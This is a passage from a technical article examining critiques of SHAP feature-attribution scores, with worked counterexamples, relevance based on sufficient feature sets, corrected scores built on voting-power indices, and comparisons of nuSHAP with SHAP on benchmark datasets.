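| $x_2$ only | 3/2, 1 | 5/4 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

If $x_1$ comes first, it raises the worth from 3/4 to 1. If it comes second, it lowers the worth from 5/4 to 1. The two orders count equally, so

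$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac14-\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac14=\tfrac18-\tfrac18=0,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac12\cdot 0=\tfrac14 .$$

The tree above is the case $\alpha=1/4$ of a family in which the outputs for $x_1=0$ are $1-6\alpha$ and $1+2\alpha$. The score of $x_1$ is 0 for every $\alpha$, while the score of $x_2$ is $\alpha$, which can be arbitrarily large. A user who computed the Shapley residuals proposed by Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues would see a warning for this tree, since the residual of $x_1$ has length 0.25.

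An exact zero takes some arranging. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, work out the scores for any tree of this shape. If the output is $a$ for $x_1=1$, $b$ for (0, 1) and $c$ for (0, 0), then

$$\phi_1=\frac a2-\frac{3b}8-\frac c8,\qquad \phi_2=\frac{b-c}8 ,$$

and $\phi_1$ is zero only if $a=\tfrac34b+\tfrac14c$. Raising the output for $x_1=1$ from 1 to 1.1 gives $x_1$ a score of 0.05. But $x_2$ keeps its 1/4, and it has the larger score for any $a$ between 0.5 and 1.5. The zero is a coincidence, then, but the ranking is not.

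### Sufficient sets and smallest changes

The objection needs a precise sense in which $x_1$ matters and $x_2$ doesn't. Huang, Marques-Silva and their co-authors take it from logic. A set $S$ of features is *sufficient* for the prediction at $x$ if fixing those features guarantees it, so that

$$f(z)=f(x)\quad\text{for every possible input } z \text{ with } z_S=x_S .$$

An *abductive explanation* is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if any member is removed. It answers "why this prediction?" and amounts to a rule with no unnecessary conditions, such as "if $x_1=1$, the output is 1".

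A *contrastive explanation* answers the question "why not some other prediction?" It is a minimal set of features for which changing their values, while keeping the rest fixed, can change the output. In the tree, $\{x_1\}$ is the only abductive explanation and the only contrastive one.

A second model shows how the two kinds are related. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) describes a function of three yes-or-no features that returns $x_2$ if $x_1=1$ and $x_3$ if $x_1=0$, so $x_1$ selects which of the other two features is returned. The scores are again computed assuming that all inputs are equally likely.

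| Input | Output | Abductive explanations | Contrastive explanations | SHAP scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 1 | $\{x_1,x_2\}$, $\{x_2,x_3\}$ | $\{x_2\}$, $\{x_1,x_3\}$ | 0, 0.375, 0.125 |
| (1, 0, 1) | 0 | $\{x_1,x_2\}$ | $\{x_1\}$, $\{x_2\}$ | −0.25, −0.375, 0.125 |

Every abductive explanation shares a feature with every contrastive one. Otherwise, the output could change while a set of features sufficient to determine it stayed fixed, which is impossible. Each abductive explanation is a minimal set that overlaps every contrastive one, and vice versa, so the same features appear across the two kinds of explanation.

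Those features are *relevant*, and any feature in neither list is *irrelevant*. All three features are relevant at (1, 1, 1), but $x_3$ is irrelevant at (1, 0, 1).

Relevance is also connected to *adversarial examples*, which are altered inputs that receive a different prediction. Researchers who study the robustness of models usually look for adversarial examples close to the original input. Huang and Marques-Silva measure closeness by which features change, and they prove that a feature is relevant exactly when it belongs to some minimal set of features that can be changed to alter the prediction. Altering the prediction therefore never requires changing an irrelevant feature.

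Continuous outputs require a choice about how large a difference counts. Létoffé and colleagues treat two outputs as the same if they differ by at most a tolerance $\delta$, and they suggest a $\delta$ no larger than 1/4 for the tree. If $\delta$ were 1/2, the outputs 1 and 3/2 would count as the same, so $x_2=1$ would be sufficient by itself and $x_2$ would become relevant.

### Counts over small functions

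In the selector, a feature's relevance and its score disagree in two ways. At (1, 1, 1), $x_1$ is relevant but scores 0, and at (1, 0, 1), $x_3$ is irrelevant but scores 1/8.

Both scores are defensible. At (1, 1, 1), $x_2$ and $x_3$ are equal, so it makes no difference which of them the selector picks. At (1, 0, 1), the output can be changed without changing $x_3$. But changing $x_1$ works only because $x_3$ is 1. If $x_3$ were 0, the selector would pick a 0 for either value of $x_1$.

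Huang and Marques-Silva explain how such scores arise. Adding a feature to a sufficient coalition can't change the coalition's worth, so every nonzero contribution comes from adding a feature to a coalition that isn't sufficient. An irrelevant feature can still change the average output of such a coalition. In the regression tree, $x_2$'s entire score comes from adding it to the empty coalition.

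To find out how often this happens, Huang and Marques-Silva checked all 16 inputs of each of the 65,536 functions with four yes-or-no features and a yes-or-no output. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) added more counts in *Explainability is NOT a Game*. The last column of the table gives the number of cases divided by the number of inputs. This is an upper limit on the share of inputs affected, because one input can supply several cases.

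| Disagreement | Functions with at least one case | Share of inputs, at most |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a nonzero score | 99.67% | 75% |
| An irrelevant feature has a larger absolute score than a relevant one | 61.72% | 10% |
| The same, and the two scores have the same sign | 11.65% | 1.1% |
| A relevant feature scores zero | 11.90% | 4.1% |
| A relevant feature scores zero and an irrelevant one doesn't | 3.96% | 0.5% |
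| An irrelevant feature has the largest absolute score of all | 1.90% | 0.2% |

The papers emphasise the percentage of functions affected, which is high partly because a function counts if just one of its 16 inputs is bad. The share of inputs affected is more informative for someone explaining a single prediction. By that measure, irrelevant features usually get small nonzero scores, misleading rankings affect at most one input in ten, and the combination seen in the regression tree is rare.

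### The largest score for an irrelevant feature

*Explainability is NOT a Game*, a preprint whose extensively revised version appeared in *Communications of the ACM* in 2024, bases its argument on one decision tree with four yes-or-no features. The tree returns 1 if $x_1=0$ and exactly one of the other three features is 1, and 0 otherwise. At the input (0, 0, 0, 0), the tree returns 0.

Fixing $x_2$, $x_3$ and $x_4$ at 0 guarantees that output whatever $x_1$ is, and no smaller set does. Changing any one of the three alters the output. So $x_2$, $x_3$ and $x_4$ are relevant and $x_1$ is irrelevant. The SHAP scores are

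$$\phi_1=\tfrac{11}{64}\approx 0.172,\qquad \phi_2=\phi_3=\phi_4=-\tfrac{23}{192}\approx-0.120 ,$$

which add up to −3/16, the output minus the average output. The one irrelevant feature has the largest absolute score.

Marques-Silva and Huang conclude that using Shapley values to explain models is "fundamentally flawed", and that any tool built on this approach is too. They give several reasons for treating irrelevant features as unimportant. Simpler explanations are better, other things being equal. If explanations didn't have to be minimal, a list of all the features would always count as one. And a feature that can take any value without affecting the prediction should not be considered important.

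They also anticipate and reject a defence based on the sign. The score of $x_1$ is positive and the other three are negative, which might mean that $x_1$ pushes towards the other output. They answer that $x_1$ plays no part in setting the output to 0 or in changing it.

That answer is too quick. Suppose the model is an alarm that, when switched on, rings if exactly one of three sensors detects something, and $x_1=0$ means that it is on. The alarm is now on and silent. The switch isn't a reason for the silence, and the alarm can ring without anyone touching the switch. But if the alarm were off, no sensor could make it ring. Learning that it is on doubles the chance of ringing, from 3/16 to 3/8, and the positive score reflects this. Someone who ranks the features by absolute score, however, will mistakenly put the switch first when explaining why the alarm is silent.

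The defence also doesn't cover every case. In 11.65% of the functions, an irrelevant feature outscores a relevant one with the same sign.

### Any number of features

An exhaustive search is feasible only for a handful of features, so Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) prove in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* that such functions exist for larger numbers of features too. They do this by using an extra feature to combine simpler functions.

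An irrelevant feature can get a nonzero score in a model built from two different functions $g$ and $h$, where $h$ returns 1 whenever $g$ does. A new feature selects $g$ when it is 0 and $h$ when it is 1. At the input being explained, the new feature is 1 and both functions return 0. Any known features that guarantee that $h$ returns 0 also guarantee that $g$ does, so no abductive explanation needs the new feature. But $h$ returns 1 more often than $g$, so learning that the new feature is 1 raises the average output, which gives that feature a positive score.

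One construction gives a relevant feature a score of zero by making it select between two copies of the same function, each with its own inputs, and giving both copies the same values. The three-feature selector is the smallest case. Every coalition has a mirror image in which the two copies trade places. The selector's contribution to one is the negative of its contribution to the other, so the total is exactly zero. This zero results from symmetry, not from a careful choice of numbers. The earlier defence of a zero score still applies, though, because both copies return the same answer at that input.

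Adding sensors to the alarm example makes its scores more lopsided. With ten sensors instead of three, the switch scores about 0.09 and each sensor about −0.01.

The proofs cover any number of features from three or four up, with one exception. The constructions that give a relevant feature a zero score need an odd number of features, or an even number if an irrelevant feature must also have a nonzero score at the same input. The proofs show that such functions exist, but not that they are common. With five features there are about 4.3 billion yes-or-no functions, and the proof guarantees a relevant feature with a zero score in only 14 of them. Huang and Marques-Silva call their lower bounds loose, and the true number is surely much higher.

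NeurIPS, the conference that published Lundberg and Lee's paper, rejected this one in 2023. The authors disclose the rejection and recommend reading the reviews, which are public.

### Class labels used as numbers

The early examples all had yes-or-no outputs. In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, Huang and Marques-Silva extended them to classifiers with more than two classes. One such classifier has a yes-or-no feature $x_1$ and two features that can be 0, 1 or 2. It returns class 1 if $x_1=1$, class 2 if $x_1=0$ and the other two features are both 2, and class 0 otherwise. At (1, 2, 2) it predicts class 1, and whether the prediction is class 1 depends only on $x_1$. But $x_1$ scores 0.019, while each of the other features scores 0.185.

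These scores come from averaging the labels 0, 1 and 2 as if they were quantities, which is a weakness because class labels are usually names. For example, suppose a classifier with two features returns class 3 if $x_1=1$, class 4 at (0, 1) and class 0 at (0, 0). At (1, 1) the scores are 0 and 0.5, the same pattern as in the regression tree. Swapping the names of classes 3 and 4 changes the scores to 0.875 and 0.375, although the classifier still sorts its inputs into the same groups.

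Users more often explain the probability of one class. Take a model that gives class 1 a probability of 1 when $x_1=1$ and 0 otherwise. If $x_1$ equals 1 half the time, $x_1$ scores 0.5 and the other features score zero, so the disagreement disappears. Létoffé and colleagues acknowledge that readers could find the multi-class examples artificial for this reason, and they respond with regression models. The regression tree's outputs are real quantities, so they can't be relabelled.

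### Continuous and smooth models

The regression tree still has only three possible outputs. Létoffé and his co-authors next let both features take any value from −1/2 to 3/2. The output is $x_1$ if $x_1$ is at least 1/2. Otherwise it is $x_2+1$ if $x_2$ is at least 1/2, and $x_2-2$ if not. At (1, 1) the worth is 1/2 with neither feature fixed, 1 with only $x_1$ fixed, 3/2 with only $x_2$ fixed, and 1 with both fixed, so $x_1$ scores 0 and $x_2$ scores 1/2.

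This function jumps at 1/2, but many models are continuous. Some satisfy a stronger condition called *Lipschitz continuity*, under which the change in output is never more than a fixed multiple of the change in input. Engineers use it to make models robust, because it limits the effect of small changes to an input. It does not rule out odd scores, however.

It doesn't. For one choice of parameter, the example in the 2024 paper simplifies to

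$$f(x_1,x_2)=1+s\,(x_1-1),$$

with both features uniform between 0 and 2. The slope $s$ depends on the region:

| | $x_1\le 1$ | $x_1>1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_2\le 1$ | 1 | 2 |
| $x_2>1$ | $7x_2-6$ | $3-x_2$ |

Whenever $x_1=1$, the output is 1. $x_2$ affects only how fast the output changes as $x_1$ moves away from 1. When $x_2$ is large, the output falls steeply as $x_1$ drops below 1, which pulls the overall average down to 3/4. Learning that $x_2=1$ excludes those steep falls and raises the average to 5/4. The worths are the same as in the tree, so $x_1$ again scores 0 and $x_2$ scores 1/4.

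Smoothing the corners doesn't solve the problem either. Létoffé and colleagues sketch how to replace the function in a narrow strip around each corner with polynomials that join smoothly at the edges, keep the output at 1 along the line $x_1=1$, and leave the averages unchanged. The resulting function has the same scores and can be made differentiable as many times as one wants. They don't write it out, but the argument is sound because a polynomial of high enough degree can meet any finite number of such conditions.

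In the Lipschitz example, $x_1=1$ is also the average value of $x_1$. In the linear model $f=x_1$, the feature $x_1$ scores zero when it equals its average, although it completely determines the output. Any method whose scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output will sometimes give zero to a relevant feature, even in simple models.

### Other distributions

All these papers assume that the features are independent and that every value is equally likely. SHAP scores depend on how likely the inputs are, while sufficiency depends only on which inputs are possible.

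Averaging over baselines shows how much this matters for the regression tree. Compared with the baseline (0, 0), $x_1$ scores +1/2 and $x_2$ scores 1. Compared with (0, 1), $x_1$ scores −1/2 and $x_2$ scores 0. Compared with (1, 0) or (1, 1), both score 0, because the output is already 1. If $x_1=1$ in a share $p$ of the population and $x_2=1$ in a share $q$, still independently, the averages are

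$$\phi_1=\frac{(1-p)(1-2q)}2,\qquad \phi_2=(1-p)(1-q).$$

For any $p$ below 1, the score of $x_1$ is zero only when $q$ is exactly 1/2, but $x_2$ has the larger absolute score whenever $q$ is below 3/4. With $p=0.5$ and $q=0.9$, $x_1$ scores −0.2 and $x_2$ scores 0.05, so the ranking agrees with relevance.

So for this tree, most distributions remove the zero, but many keep the misleading order. Choosing a different distribution does not remove the problem in general, because someone can adjust the tree to suit that distribution. With $q=0.9$, for example, changing the output for $x_1=1$ from 1 to 1.4 brings the zero back.

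Huang and Marques-Silva also report that in initial experiments the baseline version of SHAP disagreed with relevance far more often than the usual version, but they give no figures. In the tree, whether the scores fit relevance depends on the baseline, since they fit perfectly for (0, 1) but not for (0, 0).

### Trained models

A designer can deliberately build a model for which SHAP gives a bad score. So far, the evidence on whether this also happens in models trained for other reasons comes from small models.

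In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva trained decision trees on six public datasets with six to ten yes-or-no features and computed exact scores for all 3,200 possible inputs. No relevant feature scored zero, but for 995 inputs, or 31%, at least one irrelevant feature had a larger absolute score than a relevant one. The share ranged from 3.1% to 59.4% across datasets. Several of these datasets encode logical puzzles such as parity, in which features matter mainly in combination, so SHAP may misrank features more often on them than on typical data.

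The same experiment compared the SHAP software's scores with the exact scores, and the two gave the same feature ranking for only 113 of the 3,200 inputs. This approximation error is separate from any fault in the definition of the scores, but a user sees the two together.

Huang and Marques-Silva then examined two decision trees published by others. A tree for diagnosing meningitis had a misleading ranking for 151 of its 768 possible inputs, and a textbook tree for judging whether a melon is ripe had one for 82 of 486. For *decision diagrams*, which resemble trees whose branches can rejoin, the share ranged from 11.5% to 33.3% across five datasets. The figures for the trees count each possible input once, but some inputs are more common than others among real patients, so the share of misleading explanations in a hospital could be higher or lower.

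One patient is older than five and has no petechiae, small spots on the skin that can be a sign of meningitis, but the meningitis tree still predicts the disease. The patient's age combined with either the absence of vomiting or a rural home guarantees that prediction, so petechiae are irrelevant. Yet petechiae score −0.143, while vomiting and home score only 0.045 each.

A doctor could reasonably want to know both that the missing spots are evidence against the disease and that they made no difference to the tree's prediction. The negative score shows only the first.

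In this tree, a relevant feature scored zero for at least two inputs. In both, petechiae were present and sufficient by themselves. The feature that scored zero, the patient's home, was relevant only as part of a second explanation with four features, so a reader who overlooked it would have missed little.

### Two questions about one prediction

A defender of SHAP could reply to all these cases that its scores explain why a prediction differs from the average, while relevance is about which features guarantee the prediction. In the regression tree, learning that $x_2=1$ does raise the expected output from 3/4 to 5/4, and a method that measures expectations should reflect that increase.

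Huang and Marques-Silva discuss this reply as one of several criticisms of their earlier reports. They answer that they can't see what a score could mean if it is zero for the feature that decides the outcome and nonzero for a feature that plays no part. They also cite two advocates of such scores, Štrumbelj and Kononenko, who wrote in 2010 that a feature which "has no influence on the prediction" gets a contribution of zero. The counterexamples refute that claim if "influence" has its ordinary meaning.

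The scores don't violate the axiom, because $x_2$ isn't a dummy in this game. It changes the tree's output by 2 whenever $x_1=0$. Relevance is defined at a single input, and $x_2$ is irrelevant only where $x_1=1$.

In their 2026 overview, Létoffé and colleagues call scores misleading unless irrelevant features, and only those, score zero. The counterexamples show that the scores can be misleading by that definition. Whether they mislead anyone in the ordinary sense depends on what people take them to mean, and the argument that they do is based on definitions and computed examples, not on observations of people using explanations.

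Still, the reply about different questions doesn't answer the objection based on the regression tree. Suppose an electricity company charges customers on a fixed tariff 100 dollars a month. Everyone else pays the market price, which is 120 dollars in winter and 40 in summer. The four combinations of tariff and season are equally common, so the average bill is 90 dollars. A customer on the fixed tariff pays 100 dollars in winter and asks why the bill is 10 dollars above average.

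SHAP is supposed to answer this question, and it gives the tariff a score of 0 and winter a score of +10. But everyone on the fixed tariff pays 100, so the tariff accounts for the whole difference, and this customer would have paid the same in July.

The scores do have a rationale. The tariff costs more than the average market price but less than the winter price. These are two real effects of opposite sign, and they cancel when the two orders are weighted equally. The customer can't learn from the zero that there were two effects, or that the season has no bearing on the bill.

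The problem here comes from the order that starts with the season. Counting only the order that starts with the tariff would give +10 and 0, which is the answer the customer needs, but someone would have to know in advance which feature to put first. Marques-Silva and Huang suspect that some coalitions shouldn't count at all in explanations, unlike in Shapley's games. Létoffé and colleagues now favour keeping every order and replacing the average output with a value function that records only whether a coalition is sufficient.

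## A replacement built on sufficient sets

In 2023 Huang and Marques-Silva thought that Shapley values themselves were unfit for explaining models. By 2024 they blamed the value function instead. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) argue in *Towards trustable SHAP scores* that Shapley's formula is sound and that the misleading scores come from averaging the model's outputs. They keep the formula and replace the average with a yes-or-no test:

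$$v(S)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if fixing the features in } S \text{ guarantees the prediction,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

In the two-feature regression tree, $x_1=1$ guarantees the output of 1, but $x_2=1$ doesn't. Adding $x_1$ therefore raises the worth from 0 to 1 in either order, and adding $x_2$ never changes it. The *corrected SHAP scores* are 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$, whereas SHAP gave 0 and 1/4. In the electricity example, the fixed tariff gets 1 and winter gets 0, so the customer can see that the season did not affect the bill.

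Any set that contains a sufficient set is also sufficient, so the worth never falls as features join. In each order, exactly one feature raises the worth from 0 to 1. A feature's corrected score is the share of orders in which it does this. The scores are never negative, and they add up to 1 unless the model always gives the same output.

The same scores also apply to the question "why not some other prediction?" If fixing features one at a time in some order completes a sufficient set at feature $i$, then freeing them in the reverse order first allows the prediction to change at $i$. Every order has a reverse, so a feature is decisive for changing the prediction exactly as often as it is for guaranteeing it. Létoffé and colleagues prove this as a general result about Shapley values, which also applies outside machine learning.

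### Three requirements

The new value function meets three requirements that Létoffé and colleagues set. Its scores don't depend on which numbers represent the outputs, they are zero for all irrelevant features and no others, and they can be computed when the outputs are names rather than numbers.

The test only checks whether the output stays the same, so the numbers or names chosen for the classes don't affect the scores. For the classifier whose SHAP scores changed when classes 3 and 4 swapped names, the corrected scores are 1 and 0 under either naming.

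The scores meet the requirement about irrelevant features because a feature has a positive score exactly when it belongs to some minimal sufficient set. If adding feature $i$ makes a set sufficient, the enlarged set contains a minimal sufficient set. That minimal set must include $i$, since the original set wasn't sufficient, so $i$ is relevant. Conversely, if $i$ belongs to a minimal sufficient set, the rest of that set isn't sufficient without it, so $i$ contributes 1 in at least one order and has a positive score.

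Létoffé and colleagues also tried a milder change, in which $v(S)$ is the probability that the output stays the same when the features in $S$ are fixed. This needs only a small modification of the SHAP software. In tests on six small decision trees with more than two classes, SHAP gave an irrelevant feature a larger absolute score than a relevant one for 43 of the 112 possible inputs, and the modified program never did. For a model with a yes-or-no output, however, the change either leaves the SHAP scores unchanged or reverses their signs, so the switch in the alarm example would still have the largest absolute score.

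### Features as voters

Lloyd Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik used a value function of this kind in 1954 to measure power in committees. A coalition of voters is worth 1 if it can pass a motion and 0 if it can't. A voter's power is the share of all possible joining orders in which that voter turns a losing coalition into a winning one. Suppose three shareholders own 50%, 49% and 1% of a company, and a motion needs more than half the votes. The largest shareholder can pass it with the support of either of the others. Their Shapley–Shubik indices are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, so the 1% holder has as much power as the 49% holder.

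*From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores* (Létoffé, Huang and colleagues, 2024) develops the comparison by treating features as voters and sufficient sets as winning coalitions. The three-feature selector at (1, 1, 1) has the same structure as the shareholders' game, because $x_2$ together with either $x_1$ or $x_3$ guarantees the output. The corrected scores for $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6, while the SHAP scores are 0, 0.375 and 0.125. At (1, 0, 1), where only $x_1$ and $x_2$ matter, the corrected scores are 1/2, 1/2 and 0.

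Database researchers use a similar construction. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) describes a "drastic" Shapley value for the facts in a database. Its value function is 1 if a set of facts makes a query true and 0 otherwise.

### Other ways to combine explanations

Political scientists and economists have proposed many other indices of voting power, and researchers had already applied some of these indices to machine learning. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (Biradar, Izza and colleagues, 2023) addresses the problem that one prediction can have several abductive explanations. In its example, a lender approves a loan if the applicant is over 20 and wants it for education, or has a credit score above 700, or has more than 50,000 in the bank. An applicant who meets every condition has three explanations: age with purpose, credit score alone, and bank balance alone. Someone who sees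 only the first can't tell whether the credit score mattered.

They propose three ways to turn the whole list into scores. The *Holler–Packel index* counts the explanations that contain a feature. The *Deegan–Packel index* also counts them, but weights an explanation with $k$ features by $1/k$. The *Responsibility index* is $1/k$, where $k$ is the number of features in the smallest explanation that contains the feature.

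| | Age | Purpose | Credit score | Bank balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holler–Packel | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Deegan–Packel | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Responsibility | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Corrected SHAP | 1/12 | 1/12 | 5/12 | 5/12 |

The middle two rows give different scores for the selector at (1, 1, 1). Deegan–Packel gives $x_2$ a score of 1, because it is in both explanations, and gives $x_1$ and $x_3$ 1/2 each. Responsibility gives all three features 1/2.

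Biradar and colleagues prove that each of the three indices is the only one that satisfies its own list of axioms. All three lists include symmetry and a zero score for features that appear in no explanation. The lists differ in what the scores must add up to and in what should raise a feature's score. In their experiments, the indices revealed model biases that SHAP and LIME did not.

Corrected SHAP scores also depend only on the list of abductive explanations, since these determine which sets are sufficient. But a feature's corrected SHAP score can depend on explanations that don't contain it, while the other three indices use only those that do. If the lender stopped considering credit scores and bank balances, age would keep its Deegan–Packel index of 1/2, but its corrected SHAP score would rise from 1/12 to 1/2. The lower score seems reasonable for an applicant who would have got the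 loan on either of two other grounds. Someone who only wants to know age's role in its own rule may prefer a score that ignores the alternatives. Létoffé, Huang and colleagues concede that it is still unclear which power index suits explanations best.

### How nuSHAP estimates the scores

Computing the corrected scores exactly can be hard, because exact scores reveal which features are relevant, and determining relevance can itself be hard. *The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) therefore introduces nuSHAP, a program that estimates the scores using a method Castro, Gómez and Tejada published in 2009. The program draws a random order of the features, fixes them one at a time in that order, and credits the feature that completes a sufficient set. After many orders, it divides each feature's credits by the number of orders.

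The user chooses an error $\varepsilon$ and a probability $\alpha$ of exceeding it. Marques-Silva and colleagues chose 0.0015 and 0.015, which requires sampling up to about 660,000 orders by the usual normal approximation. An irrelevant feature never completes a sufficient set, so its estimate is exactly zero. A relevant feature can also get zero if it doesn't complete a sufficient set in any of the sampled orders.

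Each order requires several checks of whether a set of features is sufficient. For a complex model, checking every possible input would take far too long, so nuSHAP checks only a sample of inputs, such as the training data. A set counts as sufficient if every input in the sample that matches the explained input on those features has the same prediction. Marques-Silva (2026) gives a small example in *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, the slides from an invited talk in July. The input to explain is (1, 1, 1, 1), with prediction 1, and four inputs in the sample have prediction 0.

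| Input with prediction 0 | Features that differ from (1, 1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0, 0) | $x_1,x_2,x_3,x_4$ |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) | $x_1,x_2,x_4$ |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) | $x_1,x_2$ |
| (0, 1, 1, 0) | $x_1,x_4$ |

A sufficient set must rule out all four inputs, so it must contain at least one feature from every row. Fixing $x_1$ is enough, and so is fixing $x_2$ and $x_4$ together. The corrected scores for $x_1$ through $x_4$ are 2/3, 1/6, 0 and 1/6.

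Marques-Silva and colleagues describe such explanations as "data-accurate, but not model-accurate". Suppose the model also returns 0 for (1, 0, 0, 1), which isn't in the sample. That input differs from the explained one only on $x_2$ and $x_3$, so $x_1$ is no longer sufficient. The minimal sufficient sets become $\{x_1,x_2\}$, $\{x_1,x_3\}$ and $\{x_2,x_4\}$. The scores become 1/3, 1/3, 1/6 and 1/6, which halves the score of $x_1$ and makes $x_3$ relevant.

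### The comparison with SHAP

Marques-Silva and colleagues compared SHAP and nuSHAP on ten tables of data and on the MNIST digits. They explained 50 randomly chosen inputs from each table and 20 digits. To make the comparison fair, they recorded the inputs that SHAP generated for each explanation and gave them to nuSHAP as its sample. Létoffé and colleagues report the same figures in their 2026 overview.

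They compared the rankings of features with a measure called *rank-biased overlap*. Let $A_d$ be the share of features that the two top-$d$ lists have in common. With the settings they chose, the overlap is

$$\sum_{d=1}^{5}\frac{A_d}{2^d},$$

so the top-ranked feature alone carries half the weight. The measure is strict. Two rankings that have the same first five features in reverse order score only 0.12. (The slides show 0.42 for this case, which is the value when all five depths count equally.)

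The table gives the average overlap with SHAP's ranking by absolute score. The values in the column for random rankings come from setting $A_d$ in the formula to $d/n$, its average for two random orders of $n$ features.

| Data | Features | Model | Average overlap | Random rankings | SHAP, seconds | nuSHAP, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 14 | Logistic regression | 0.31 | 0.13 | 3.4 | 1.9 |
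| corral | 6 | Logistic regression | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| iris | 4 | Decision tree | 0.84 | 0.41 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| mux6 | 6 | Decision tree | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| connect_4 | 42 | Nearest neighbours | 0.19 | 0.04 | 21.7 | 4.5 |
| spambase | 57 | Nearest neighbours | 0.42 | 0.03 | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| spectf | 44 | Nearest neighbours | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.7 | 2.9 |
| clean1 | 166 | Boosted trees | 0.17 | 0.01 | 6.8 | 2.7 |
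| coil2000 | 85 | Boosted trees | 0.08 | 0.02 | 28.2 | 1.7 |
| dna | 180 | Boosted trees | 0.43 | 0.01 | 23.0 | 4.5 |
| MNIST | 784 | Neural network | 0.00 | 0.00 | 281.3 | 48.9 |

The average overlap between the two programs exceeds the random level on all ten tables, so Létoffé and colleagues go too far in seeing "essentially no correlation" between them. The overlap can't reach 1, because the sum stops at five places. Identical rankings score 0.97, or 0.94 when there are only four features. Marques-Silva and colleagues find it surprising that the overlap never reaches 1, but the highest values they report are 0.97 for mux6 and 0.94 for iris, so the two programs evidently ranked the features identically on some inputs.

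The programs often disagree, and on MNIST they agree on almost nothing. nuSHAP may be partly responsible. The scores of the 784 pixels add up to 1, so they average 0.0013, which is less than the error of 0.0015 that the settings allow. The sample for each digit contained about 2,900 inputs, a tiny fraction of the possible images. If fewer than five features are relevant, nuSHAP fills the rest of its top five arbitrarily from features that all score zero.

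The cleanest comparison is on corral and mux6. Each has six yes-or-no features, so only 64 inputs are possible. The samples covered nearly all of them, which made nuSHAP's tests of sufficiency almost exact. SHAP also ran its exact method on these data, so the remaining disagreement comes mostly from the difference between the two definitions.

Marques-Silva takes the low overlap as proof that SHAP's results are "of very poor quality", arguing that nuSHAP is guaranteed not to mislead. But that guarantee only means nuSHAP's scores agree with relevance. Someone who wants to know why a prediction differs from the average could use the same table to conclude that nuSHAP ranks features badly. The experiments measured rankings and running times, and did not test either kind of score with users.

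On the larger problems, nuSHAP ran faster, although it had the advantage of using inputs that SHAP had already generated. In July 2026, Marques-Silva still described the program as a prototype.

### The price of a yes-or-no test

The corrected scores have no sign and don't measure the size of an effect. In the lender's linear model, only income and debt together guarantee an applicant's exact score, so each gets 1/2. SHAP's values of +5 and −4 show that income raised the score by 5 and debt lowered it by 4. In the meningitis example, the absence of skin spots would get zero, and the doctor wouldn't learn that it was evidence against the disease.

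For a numerical output, the scores also depend on how large a difference counts as a change. An example is the model $10x_1+x_2$ with two yes-or-no features, at the input (1, 1).

| Differences that count as no change | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Up to a limit from 1 to just under 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Up to a limit from 10 to just under 11 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
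| Up to 11 or more | 0 | 0 |

With a strict limit, both features must be fixed to guarantee the output. As the limit loosens, fixing $x_1$ alone becomes enough, then fixing either feature is enough, and finally neither needs to be fixed. The scores jump from one case to the next, although $x_1$ has ten times the effect of $x_2$ in all of them.

Létoffé and colleagues made a mistake with this choice in their 2024 paper. They set the limit for the regression tree at 0.5 and treated a difference of exactly 0.5 as no change. With that limit, $x_2=1$ is also sufficient, so the scores should be 1/2 and 1/2 instead of 1 and 0. The 2026 overview avoids this by requiring equal outputs for the tree, but it gives no general rule for choosing the limit. Classifiers don't have this problem, because two outputs are either the same class or not.

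Rare inputs cause problems for classifiers too. In the sample of seven inputs, adding (1, 0, 0, 1) would change the scores by the same amount even if that input occurred once in a billion cases or could never occur. The earlier dispute over whether to count impossible inputs therefore applies to the corrected scores as well. For the model $x_1$ with two features that always have the same value, those scores are 1 and 0 if every combination counts, and 1/2 and 1/2 if only possible inputs count.

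The 2025 and 2026 papers come closest to an answer by letting the user choose the sample. Training data contain no impossible inputs, but they are sparse. If every measurement in an input is unique in the sample, any one feature singles it out and counts as sufficient, so all the features get equal scores. Sundararajan and Najmi found the same fault in conditional scores for the diabetes records. Marques-Silva and colleagues let the user treat close values as equal, but the user must then choose another limit for each feature. In their own comparison, they took the sample from SHAP, which splices values from different cases, so it could include impossible inputs.

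Biradar and colleagues mention *probabilistic abductive explanations*, sets of features that preserve the prediction with high probability instead of certainty. A value function built on them would ignore very rare exceptions, but it would lose the guarantee about irrelevant features. In the alarm example, the alarm is silent for 13 of the 16 possible inputs, or 81%. Learning that it is switched on lowers the chance of silence to 62.5%. If the threshold for sufficiency is 80%, the empty set is sufficient but the switch alone is not. The scores are then −1/4 for the switch and 1/12 for each sensor, so the one irrelevant feature again has the largest absolute score.

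## What a score says about changing a feature

People who receive an explanation often want to use it to decide what to change. Kumar and colleagues show how a SHAP score can mislead them, using the one-feature model $f(x)=2-(x-1)^2$, where $x$ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Someone with $x=1$ gets an output of 2 and a score of +2. The curve peaks at $x=1$, so any change in $x$ would lower the output. But this person might expect a higher $x$ to raise it, since the score is positive and $x$ is already above average.

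### Height and slope

A single feature gets the whole difference between the prediction and the average output, so its score is

$$\phi(x)=f(x)-\mathbb{E}[f(X)].$$

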